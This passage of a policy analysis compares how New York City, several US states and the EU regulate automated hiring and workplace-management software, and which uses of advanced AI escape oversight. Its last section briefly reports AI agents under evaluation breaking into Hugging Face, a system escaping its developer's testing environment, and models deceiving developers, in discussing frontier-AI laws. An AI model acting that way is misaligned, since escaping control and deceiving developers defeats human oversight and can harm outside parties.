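The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may use them in ways they believe the law does not cover. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those violating the law, which is the problem the study's title refers to. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools might be fair, or employers with worse results might have decided that the law did not cover them.

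The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The department had reviewed the websites of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, to complain about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had received only two complaints about the law in roughly two years.

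The audit is stronger evidence about enforcement than the student study, because two sets of officials looked at the same companies and got very different counts. It does not measure how many employers in the city comply, since it covered only 32 companies and the auditors could identify only potential violations. The auditors, like the students, could not easily tell which companies had to post a bias audit, because that depended on how recruiters used the score.

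### How employers decide that a law does not apply

New York City's threshold explains much of this. The law covers a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. The department's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. An employer that counts the software's score and an interviewer's score equally is outside the law. Colorado's August draft uses almost the same situation, a score "equally weighted" with those of the interviewers, as an example of a decision that the employer must explain.

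The table applies each law's threshold to four ways of using a score in hiring. The Colorado entries assume the final rules keep Standard 2, and some of the others are judgments about wording that no court has interpreted.

| How the employer uses the score | New York City | California privacy rules | Colorado | Connecticut | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects low scores automatically | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
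| Recruiter opens only the top-rated résumés | Probably | Probably | Covered | Probably | Covered |
| Score counts the same as an interview | Not covered | Usually not | Probably | Probably | Covered |
| Trained manager sees the score, studies everything else and decides | Usually not | Not covered | Probably not | Unclear | Covered |

Each threshold spares employers and applicants notices about trivial uses of software. Governor Gavin Newsom complained that California's SB 7 would require such notices, and the same complaint would be fair about Illinois's law. But in the third and fourth rows, whether the law applies depends on the weights in a spreadsheet or on how long a manager spent on a file, and only the employer knows these things. The employer therefore makes the first decision about whether it is covered, and usually nobody reviews that decision.

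An employer can honestly misjudge whether the law applies. A human resources director may believe that her recruiters look at every application when, in a busy week, they read only the first page of the ranking. If she concludes that the law does not apply, she sends no notice, so the applicant does not learn about the software and has no reason to complain. Officials who depend on complaints then do not find out. We would therefore expect something like New York City's two complaints whether almost every employer complied or hardly any did.

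This also limits Colorado's presumption, which would help the attorney general only once a dispute has begun. Even the duty to keep records for three years applies only to employers that use covered software, so a company that wrongly thinks it is exempt may have thrown away the evidence before anyone asks for it.

The threshold matters less in California, where an applicant can use her ordinary right to see her data and may find a score that no notice mentioned. None of the other four laws gives her that right. Legislators could also require an employer that scores applicants to record why it thinks a law does not apply, and to produce the record on request. The employer would write a page for each tool, and an official could read it without having to guess what the recruiters did.

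## The European Union: workers covered, with delays and gaps

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covered workers from the start. It gives rights to every identifiable person whose data an organization handles, including consumers, employees and job applicants. The EU has since passed an AI law that treats employment as a high-risk field, and another law for people who work through apps. European workers therefore have far more rights on paper than most American workers, but some of the duties in these laws have not taken effect, and the strictest rules do not cover ordinary employees.

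The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, which apply directly in all 27 member states. The law on app work is a directive, which each state has to write into its own law by a deadline.

### The GDPR at work

If Ana, the hypothetical warehouse worker, were employed by the same retailer in the EU, she could see and correct her pick log, as she could in California. The retailer would normally have a month to respond. Self-employed drivers and rejected applicants have the same rights.

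The retailer also needs a legal ground for collecting the log, a requirement few US state laws impose. It can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that a worker can freely refuse her employer. It would usually have to show that it needs the data to run the warehouse and collects no more than necessary.

Article 22 of the GDPR bars companies from subjecting a person to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Exceptions apply where automation is necessary for a contract with her, where a law allows it, or where she explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let her reach a human, give her side and contest the result.

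The word "solely" sets a high threshold for how much a system must influence a decision, much like the one in Texas's privacy law. The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, lowered it in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a loan, but the same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants, so Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions would be harder to win in Europe.

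Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states add more specific rules for employment, by law or through collective agreements. The EU partly agrees with American employers that work needs different rules from shopping, but its member states may only adapt workers' rights, not remove them. In 2023 the Court of Justice said that a German provision on teachers' data could not count as a specific rule if it merely repeated the GDPR. A specific rule has to include measures that protect workers' dignity and interests.

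### Fines on Uber and H&M

On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty ever issued under European privacy law, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). After 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group, Dutch officials took the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

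Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. No one reviewed the cases first. The authority found that this broke Article 22 and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

The GDPR caps such fines at 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and this one was roughly 46 percent of the maximum (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The GDPR also protects the self-employed, so the drivers did not have to prove that they were employees, whereas California's SB 947 covers only employees. But the fine came four years after the practice ended, and the money does not go to the drivers, who would have to sue for compensation.

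In October 2020 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million over a service center in Nuremberg, where managers had kept notes on the private lives of several hundred employees since at least 2014. They interviewed people who returned from vacation or sick leave and wrote down holiday stories, symptoms and diagnoses. Some also recorded family problems and religious beliefs they had heard about in casual conversation. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, which they combined with performance records to make decisions about people's jobs. The case involved no automated decisions. H&M apologized and agreed to pay compensation.

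Article 22 could not have helped these employees, because people made every decision. The GDPR's general limits on collecting data, which have no influence threshold, still applied. But the employees learned of the notes only because a configuration error in 2019 opened the files to the whole company for a few hours.

### Access as evidence, and a proposal to limit it

Workers have also used the right of access to find out how software manages them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes six Uber drivers who asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

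In a related case, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement, because it had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. California's privacy rules use a similar test.

These cases may become harder to win. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed amendments to EU digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. The part that would change the GDPR, which is still before the European Parliament, could let an employer resist a request for data by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute rather than to protect her privacy. Employers' lawyers in the United States object to access rights for the same reason. At present the motive does not matter. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a dental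 patient could get a free copy of his records even if he wanted them for a claim against the dentist.

The Omnibus would also weaken Article 22. A company could call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision, which would have helped Uber. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the amendments to four past cases, including the Uber and Ola ones, and concluded that workers would have found it harder to prove what had happened to them. The institute belongs to the union movement, and its conclusions are predictions of how courts would read the new text. The Commission published the proposal without a full impact assessment, but expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

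### The AI Act's employment rules

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Its list of these systems includes AI that recruits or screens applicants, affects promotion or dismissal, assigns tasks based on a person's behavior or traits, or monitors and evaluates workers. Connecticut's AI law leaves out monitoring.

Under the act's influence threshold, a listed system is not high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. Employers would find this exception hard to use. It never applies to software that profiles people, so AI that scored Ana would be high-risk even if a well-trained supervisor studied her whole file before deciding. A developer that claims the exception has to write down its reasons before it sells the system, so officials would at least have a document to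 check, whereas in New York City an employer can decide privately that the city's law does not apply to it.

The act gives most of the work to developers, who must test and document their systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers have lighter duties. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, stresses the duties to tell workers before using a high-risk system and to ensure human oversight. The employer must also tell workers' representatives. If a high-risk system contributes to an important decision about a person, that person can ask the employer to explain the system's role. But most private employers do not have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment that the act requires of public bodies.

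One of the act's employment rules has been in force since February 2025. It bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers emotions read from physical signals such as a face or a voice, so software that analyzes only the text of a call probably falls outside it. In Britain, which has left the EU, *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3 percent of the telecom and finance call-center workers surveyed face constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. Union representatives there say that the scores can change variable pay by up to 40 percent. An EU employer that scored voices this way would take a serious legal risk.

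The act also lets member states keep or pass laws that protect workers better, whereas Texas's AI act stops cities from adding anything.

### Sixteen months' delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply to employers from August 2, 2026, but amendments that the EU passed earlier that year moved the date to December 2, 2027. The amendments also weakened companies' duty to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it.

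The delay may affect workers for much longer than sixteen months. The AI Act does not apply to systems already on the market when the rules start unless their developers later change the design significantly. A private employer that installed scoring software in October 2027 could keep using it for years without having to meet the act's high-risk duties, and each month of delay increases the number of exempt systems.

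The delay is weak evidence that legislators were hostile to workers in particular. The same amendments postponed the duties on AI in school admissions, lending, policing, migration and the courts, and legislators left the ban on emotion recognition at work in force. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. Business lobbying probably contributed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause, but their letter was about the AI Act in general.

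### Stricter rules for app workers

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives them much more protection than the GDPR does. It presumes they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them. Workers can also have a person review important decisions.

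Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing these systems and give workers a private channel to talk to each other. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a 2020 Bologna court ruling to explain why these rules are needed. The court found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike.

The directive is unusually broad. It covers software that only supports a decision, so a platform cannot avoid it by having a manager approve the result. It also covers automated systems whether or not they count as AI. Its rules on software apply to self-employed workers too.

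Member states had until December 2, 2026 to pass the laws the directive requires. The day before, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. A courier in Berlin generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until Germany acts. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on the day of the deadline the Commission urged states to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also ask the Court of Justice to fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for passing its whistleblower law late.

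| | GDPR | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Everyone | Applicants and workers, among others | People who work through platforms |
| Software covered | Any that processes personal data, with extra limits on fully automated decisions | AI that recruits, manages or monitors | Any automated system that monitors workers, or makes or supports important decisions |
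| Human involvement | On request, for some fully automated decisions | Oversight of the system | Only a person may suspend or dismiss |
| Workers' representatives | Collective agreements may add rules | Must receive notice | Platform must inform and consult them |
| In force | Since 2018 | Emotion ban since February 2025, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Deadline passed in December 2026, with few national laws |

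Nothing in the right-hand column applies to Ana, because a retailer's warehouse is not a platform. The AI Act may not help her either. The retailer's software might divide the items she picked by the hours she worked, then list everyone below a target that a manager set. The act covers systems that infer how to produce an output, and a formula that a person wrote probably does not count as AI. If a supervisor genuinely reviewed her case, the retailer could dismiss her on the basis of that list, and only the GDPR's general rules would apply to the software. National dismissal law might protect her, depending on the country.

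This gap affects many people. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite an October survey in which 42 percent of small and medium-sized EU companies said they used AI or algorithmic management, and 36 percent named performance monitoring among their uses. They also point out that a system can satisfy every data protection rule and still set unreasonable targets. Ana's employer might lawfully keep an accurate log of her work pace and let her see it, even though that pace is injuring her back.

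### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission plans to close part of this gap with a Quality Jobs Act, which would include rules on algorithmic management for ordinary employees. On November 30, Aloisi and De Stefano reported that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped it would be ready in early December. As of December 5, 2026, the Commission had not announced it.

Even then it will only be a proposal, which Parliament and the member states' governments can change or reject. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, new rules would apply in Ana's warehouse at the end of 2031.

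The Commission has published its aims for the algorithmic-management part but no legal text. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists two aims, making automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. According to Pape, the Commission may also cut paperwork and clarify how the new rules fit with existing ones, so some employers could have fewer duties. As of August, the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several laws, according to Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026), written for the law firm DLA Piper.

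In December 2025 Parliament called for a new directive that would guarantee workers transparency, human oversight, data protection, and information and consultation. Parliament cannot propose laws itself, and the Commission replied by letter in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026). Susanna Salovaara, who lobbies in Brussels for two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the rules, Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports.

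### What employers and unions asked for

BusinessEurope, the main EU employers' group, argues that jobs in Europe are generally good and much better than in other regions. According to Pape's summary, it also warned against excessive regulation that could harm competitiveness, and doubted that the EU could usefully measure job quality. It was objecting to the whole project more than to any particular rule on software.

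The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants a binding law that keeps humans in control of automated management. When the Commission opened its second consultation in July 2026, the ETUC called the proposals "not ambitious enough", according to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions. It complained that the Commission often listed non-legislative action among the options.

In an October letter to members of Parliament, the union confederation ETUC (2025) asked for a dedicated directive on algorithmic management and AI at work, with human oversight and a key role for unions. Two months later Parliament called for a directive with several of the same features. Parliament was already working on its resolution, so the letter did not start the process, though it may have influenced the text. In January ETUC (2026) again called for binding legislation in its reply to the Commission's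 first consultation.

The EU also has a transparency register, in which organizations that lobby its institutions disclose their clients or interests and estimate their yearly spending. The register would not show how much anyone spent on the Quality Jobs Act because, as in Virginia and California, organizations do not break down their totals by law. It also excludes what unions and employers do as official participants in EU social dialogue, including their replies to these consultations.

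The consultation replies are better evidence of who took part. The Commission heard from 12 union organizations and 22 employer organizations in the first round. It is hard to judge influence from these counts, because the ETUC represents most of Europe's organized workers, while employers divide into groups by size and sector. SGI Europe's *First-phase consultation of social partners under Article 154 TFEU* (2026), for example, is a reply from employers that provide public services such as energy, water and transport.

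The EU's unions were part of the process from the start, unlike consumer advocates in Virginia.

### Why Europe covers workers

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, gives "everyone" the right to the protection of personal data. Drafters who start from that right have to justify leaving workers out, while American drafters who started from consumer law would have had to think of adding them. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, had ruled in 1992 that private life can extend to a person's work.

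California is a useful test of this explanation because its constitution has protected privacy since 1972 and its courts apply that right to private companies. The right is consistent with the state's unusually broad definition of a consumer, but it did not stop legislators from exempting most employee data in 2019 once employers asked them to. EU legislators who wanted a similar exemption would also have had to get around the Charter, which national parliaments cannot amend on their own and which the Court of Justice has used to strike down EU laws.

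The EU's treaties also require the Commission to consult unions and employers twice before it proposes a law on working conditions. The two sides can then negotiate their own agreement, which governments can make binding. They did this in the 1990s for parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term contracts. In New York, by contrast, a union that wants a law on software has to find a sponsor for a bill and then depends on the governor to sign it.

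This explains the Platform Work Directive and the Quality Jobs Act better than it explains the GDPR. The GDPR and the AI Act, the laws that protect Ana, rest on powers over data protection and the single market, so the Commission did not have to use the procedure for them. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the resolution that asks for a new directive, cites both the social-policy power and the data-protection power. The treaties exclude pay and the right to strike from the social-policy power, so any EU rule on software that sets individual wages would have to avoid regulating the wages themselves.

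Union strength does not fully explain the EU's coverage of workers either. Only about one in ten French employees belongs to a union, close to the American rate, yet French workers have the same GDPR rights as workers in heavily unionized Sweden. French unions do have more influence than their membership suggests, because the government extends their agreements with employers to most of the workforce.

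Works councils, which employees elect to represent them inside a company, partly explain why the AI Act requires employers to notify workers' representatives. Since 1972, German employers have needed the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. These employers already have to explain their software to the council, so the Act's notice requirement adds little work. The requirement makes sense only in countries where many workplaces have representatives.

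Works councils do not explain why the GDPR covers workers, since many EU states have weak ones or none, and most small German firms have none. Even a strong council may hear about a system too late. Pannini and Benassi found that call-center employers in Britain often consulted representatives after they had already decided to adopt AI, and Aloisi and De Stefano argue that unions should bargain over a system's design instead of hearing about it shortly before installation. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. The sample is small, and firms that agree to such an experiment may already get on well with their staff.

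## Which uses of advanced AI the pattern suggests will escape oversight

State laws on workplace software have similar gaps, which gives some basis for guessing which uses of advanced AI legislators will miss. Five features should make a use more likely to escape oversight, and each comes from one or more of the four explanations for the employment exemption.

| Feature | Why it helps a use escape | Explanation it comes from |
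|---|---|---|
| The affected person is not the customer | Consumer laws give their rights to customers | Copied text |
| The system runs inside the company that uses it | Consumer and product laws start from a sale, and outsiders cannot see the system | Copied text |
| A person formally signs the decision | Influence thresholds exclude decisions that people make | Lobbying |
| No committee or agency owns the subject | Nobody has the job of writing or enforcing a rule | Copied text |
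| The affected people are unorganized | Nobody lobbies for them | Lobbying and union strength |

None of these features come from the view that employment needs different rules. That view predicts that legislators will write separate laws for work, leaving a gap only until they do.

The features come from laws on hiring and management, so they were bound to fit AI that manages staff. The other four uses in the next table are a fairer test because most of the laws that might cover them are unrelated to the employment exemption.

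| Use | Not the customer | Inside the company | Person signs | No owner | Unorganized | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that manage staff | Yes | Yes | For dismissals | No | Mostly | Partly covered in some places |
| Training AI on workers' activity | Yes | Yes | No decision to sign | Yes | Mostly | Mostly escapes in the US, covered in the EU |
| Chatbots for employees | Yes | Yes | Usually no decision | Yes | Mostly | Mostly escapes in the US |
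| Agents dealing between businesses | Mostly | No | Sometimes | No | Small firms are | No special rules, but general law applies |
| Developers' own use of their strongest models | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes, until 2025 | Yes | Covered in three states, for catastrophes |

The last row is a clear failure, because the features predict that this use would escape.

### AI agents that manage staff

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. Suppose the retailer that employs Ana, the hypothetical warehouse worker, has an agent run her shift. Every morning the agent sets targets, assigns aisles and sends reminders, and it writes a note about anyone who falls behind. After three months a manager reads the notes and fires her.

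The features predict that legislators will regulate the use of AI to dismiss a worker, but not its use to give the hundreds of instructions that led to the dismissal. Existing laws roughly fit this prediction. The AI laws in Colorado and Connecticut leave out most scheduling and task assignment, and New York City's covers only hiring and promotion. Illinois is the main exception because it bans discriminatory AI in all the terms of employment.

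A manager's signature protects an employer less when software acts as an agent than when it only scores people, because managers don't sign off on aisle assignments. California's privacy rules cover the assignment of work, but only where software replaces human decision-making. From January 2027, they should apply to an agent that assigns aisles on its own, but not to an older tool that suggested assignments to a supervisor. The retailer would have to tell Ana about the agent and explain its logic if she asked.

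The retailer could avoid these duties by having a supervisor approve each day's assignments, but only if she actually reviewed them. At 30 seconds per picker, reviewing assignments for 800 people would take her six hours and forty minutes a day. An employer that automates more thoroughly may therefore become subject to a law it used to avoid.

Agents pose a different problem for California's SB 947, which requires a person to corroborate a dismissal that rests mainly on software. If the agent also wrote the attendance summary and warning letters in Ana's file, the manager may find only the software's own output there.

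### Training AI on workers' recorded activity

A company that wants AI to do a job can train it on recordings of people doing that job, such as their screens, phone calls or hand movements. Suppose the retailer gives its pickers head-mounted cameras and trains warehouse robots on the video. The robots may eventually replace Ana, but the retailer has not made a decision about her, so the laws on automated employment decisions do not apply.

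That leaves privacy law, and 23 of the 24 state privacy laws exempt workers. Texas's exemption for employment data arguably doesn't extend to training a robot. But this doesn't help Ana, who was not a consumer because the camera recorded her at work.

In California, a retailer that records a worker must tell her what it records and why. She can ask for a copy of the video and stop the retailer from selling it to a robotics company, but she has no general right to stop the retailer from training its own robots on it. The state's privacy agency requires businesses to assess the risks of training certain kinds of AI on personal data. These are mainly systems that make significant decisions about people or recognize faces or emotions, not robots that lift boxes.

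The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 fits the prediction badly. It makes private companies get written consent before they collect face scans, hand scans or voiceprints, and lets people sue if they don't. Legislators passed it after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt, so they were mainly thinking of customers. But they did not limit the right to consumers, and employees have since sued employers over fingerprint time clocks. The law covers ordinary video only if software extracts a scan from it, and it lets employers make consent a condition of the job.

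Performers have also won some protection. In 2024 California passed a law, supported by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, on contract terms that let a company use a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness in place of work she would have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and she had neither a lawyer nor a union representing her. Actors and warehouse pickers face a similar threat, but the law protects the group whose union made it a priority, as the feature about organization predicts.

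In the EU, this use does not escape oversight. Under the GDPR, the retailer needs a legal ground to train on Ana's data, and she can usually object. A German works council could also delay the use of the cameras. The proposed Digital Omnibus would confirm that companies may rely on their legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, though people would keep a right to object. Ana's position therefore depends mostly on whether the local privacy law was written to protect everyone or just consumers.

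### Chatbots for employees

In 2025, state legislators began to regulate companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, after reports that teenagers had harmed themselves following long conversations with chatbots. New York's law took effect that November and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to disclose that the companion is not human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law also lets people sue.

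Both laws also exempt business uses. California's excludes a bot that a company uses only for purposes such as customer service, its own operations or productivity. New York's excludes a system that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity. These exemptions mostly make sense, since a chatbot that answers payroll questions doesn't need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

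The exemptions are harder to defend when an employer provides a chatbot to support its staff's well-being. Suppose Ana has hurt her back, and one night she tells the retailer's support chatbot that she cannot go on. If she had said this to a companion app on her own phone, New York law would require the operator to detect it and refer her to a crisis service. The retailer could argue that its chatbot is exempt because it is solely for internal purposes, even though the retailer may be able to read what she wrote. That argument would be weaker under California's wording, because comforting an injured worker is hard to describe as an operational purpose.

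Later laws have concentrated on children. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, requires chatbot services to disclose that users are talking to AI and to protect minors, according to Epstein Becker Green. The federal frontier bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would expressly preserve state laws that protect minors from AI. Parents are not organized like a union, but legislators hear from them constantly and can campaign more easily on a child's death than on an employee's complaint about a human resources chatbot.

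The prediction is wrong in some cases. From October 2027, Connecticut employers that use employment-decision software to interact directly with applicants or staff must tell them so, unless it is obvious. This should cover a chatbot that conducts interviews, but not one that only answers questions about benefits. The EU's AI Act requires that anyone talking to a chatbot be told it is one, unless that is obvious, and has no exemption for employees.

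### Agents dealing between businesses

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent negotiates with a small company that makes work gloves, and cuts the order by half after the owner's software agent rejects a discount. No person at either company reads the exchange. State privacy laws give the owner no rights over the data about her that the retailer's agent used, because she was acting in a commercial context. Laws on automated decisions mostly protect individuals seeking things like jobs, loans or housing.

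But general law covers much of what can go wrong. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted since 1999, lets electronic agents form a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms. The retailer cannot get out of a bad deal just by blaming its software, and the owner can sue if the retailer breaks the contract. Fraud and antitrust law also apply. Since January 2026, California's antitrust act has barred companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends.

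The antitrust rule supports the idea that ownership matters. Officials who already enforced competition law could take on pricing software without a new agency or a new class of protected people. Europe offers some support too. Since 2020, online platforms there have had to explain account suspensions to the businesses that sell through them, but the Digital Omnibus would repeal that regulation. Those businesses include millions of small firms with little lobbying power.

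This case is weak evidence of failed oversight, because two companies can usually protect themselves by contract, and legislators may have good reason to leave them alone. The companies' workers are more likely to be overlooked. If the retailer's agent promised a supplier same-day dispatch, Ana's target might rise to meet that promise. She is not a party to the contract, and a law on employers' automated decisions might not cover a delivery promise between companies.

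### Developers' own use of their strongest models

AI companies use their strongest models to write code and do research before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Using a model only inside the company is called internal deployment. It can harm people who have no dealings with the developer. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the evaluator METR.

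The features predict that this use will escape oversight almost entirely. The public is not the customer, the system runs inside the company, no agency was responsible for it before 2025, and strangers who might be hurt by a future accident are almost completely unorganized.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI developers' internal use of their own models, which the pattern suggests would escape oversight. The law applies to frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, which it identifies by the computing power used to train them. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

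New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have a similar structure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with the June 2026 federal draft and reports that the draft's rules on decisions about internal use closely track the state laws. It also treats the draft's separate channel for reporting risks from internal use as an addition, but California's SB 53 already has one. New York and Illinois require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois will also require outside audits.

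These laws still have gaps, and the gaps are close to what the features would predict:

- A developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model to others. A model that stays inside the company needs no such report, and the regular summaries about internal use are confidential.
- Under the state laws, a model that escapes its developer's control is generally a reportable incident only if it causes actual harm, although a developer must also report some cases in which a model deceives it.
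- A catastrophe means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

The last limit matters most to workers. If a developer used its unreleased model to rank its own engineers and fired the bottom tenth, the frontier laws would not cover this, even if the same model was subject to quarterly reports on cyberattack risk. The frontier laws of California and Illinois do protect engineers as whistleblowers, but for reporting dangers the model poses to others.

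The EU's AI Act has the opposite gap. It covers an employer that builds software to manage its own staff, because it treats a company that puts a system into service for its own use much like one that sells it. But its duties on general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. The preamble says these duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing others with a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

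A developer that uses an unreleased model to build its next product might fail that test, since the work could be essential to the product. But the AI Act's exception for research and development before release would give the developer another argument for exemption. EU law therefore covers Ana's employer better than most American law, but covers a laboratory's unreleased models less clearly than California's SB 53. This is probably because the AI Act's drafters started from product-safety law, which applies once a company sells something, while SB 53's drafters started from catastrophic risk.

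### Does fear of catastrophe follow a different politics?

The prediction failed in California, New York and Illinois, which could mean that legislators treat catastrophic risks differently from ordinary harms at work. One good reason to expect this is that legislators can imagine being victims of a large cyberattack or an engineered disease, but they won't be the warehouse pickers covered by a bill on pick rates. Another is that laws on catastrophic risk impose costs on very few companies. A law on workplace software affects nearly every employer in a state, whereas a law that applies only above $500 million in revenue and very large amounts of computing power gives most members of a chamber of commerce no reason to oppose it.

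The federal bill's sponsors presented this as a strength. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin said the bill focused on "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

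But the politics differ less than the results. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad California bill on frontier models, and a year later he signed the narrower SB 53. He also vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated dismissals, and later signed the narrower SB 947. Companies won lighter duties in both cases. The main difference is that legislators never proposed to exempt internal use from the frontier law.

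The three state laws are also not independent. New York and Illinois followed California's framework, and the federal draft followed all three, much as many states copied the sentence that excludes workers from privacy laws. If California's drafters had covered only released models, the others might well have done the same. Copying can spread inclusions as well as exclusions, and it may explain most of this failure without any special fear of catastrophe.

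The best evidence that the politics could be different is the part of the federal bill that goes beyond state laws. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside assessor. The assessor would have to cover internal use as well as released models and report at least every six months.

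The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. None of the American workplace laws gives an official such power over an employer's software. However, the same section would bar the federal government from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe in any other way.

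This bill has not passed, and companies may still weaken it. For now, the evidence supports modestly revising the pattern so that running inside a company helps a use of AI escape oversight only when the harm is ordinary. This exception was added after the pattern failed, so the revised version needs to hold in new cases before it deserves much confidence.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, with four other House members. The 269-page draft mainly covers model safety and effects on the workforce, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

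The draft would preempt some state laws for three years. It would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States would keep their laws of general application, their common-law remedies and their power over the use and deployment of AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

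The summary does not mention employment in this part, but lawyers for employers read the draft as leaving workplace laws in place. Epstein Becker Green expects the laws in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and New York City to survive it. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) lists employment and privacy among the areas where companies would still face differing state rules.

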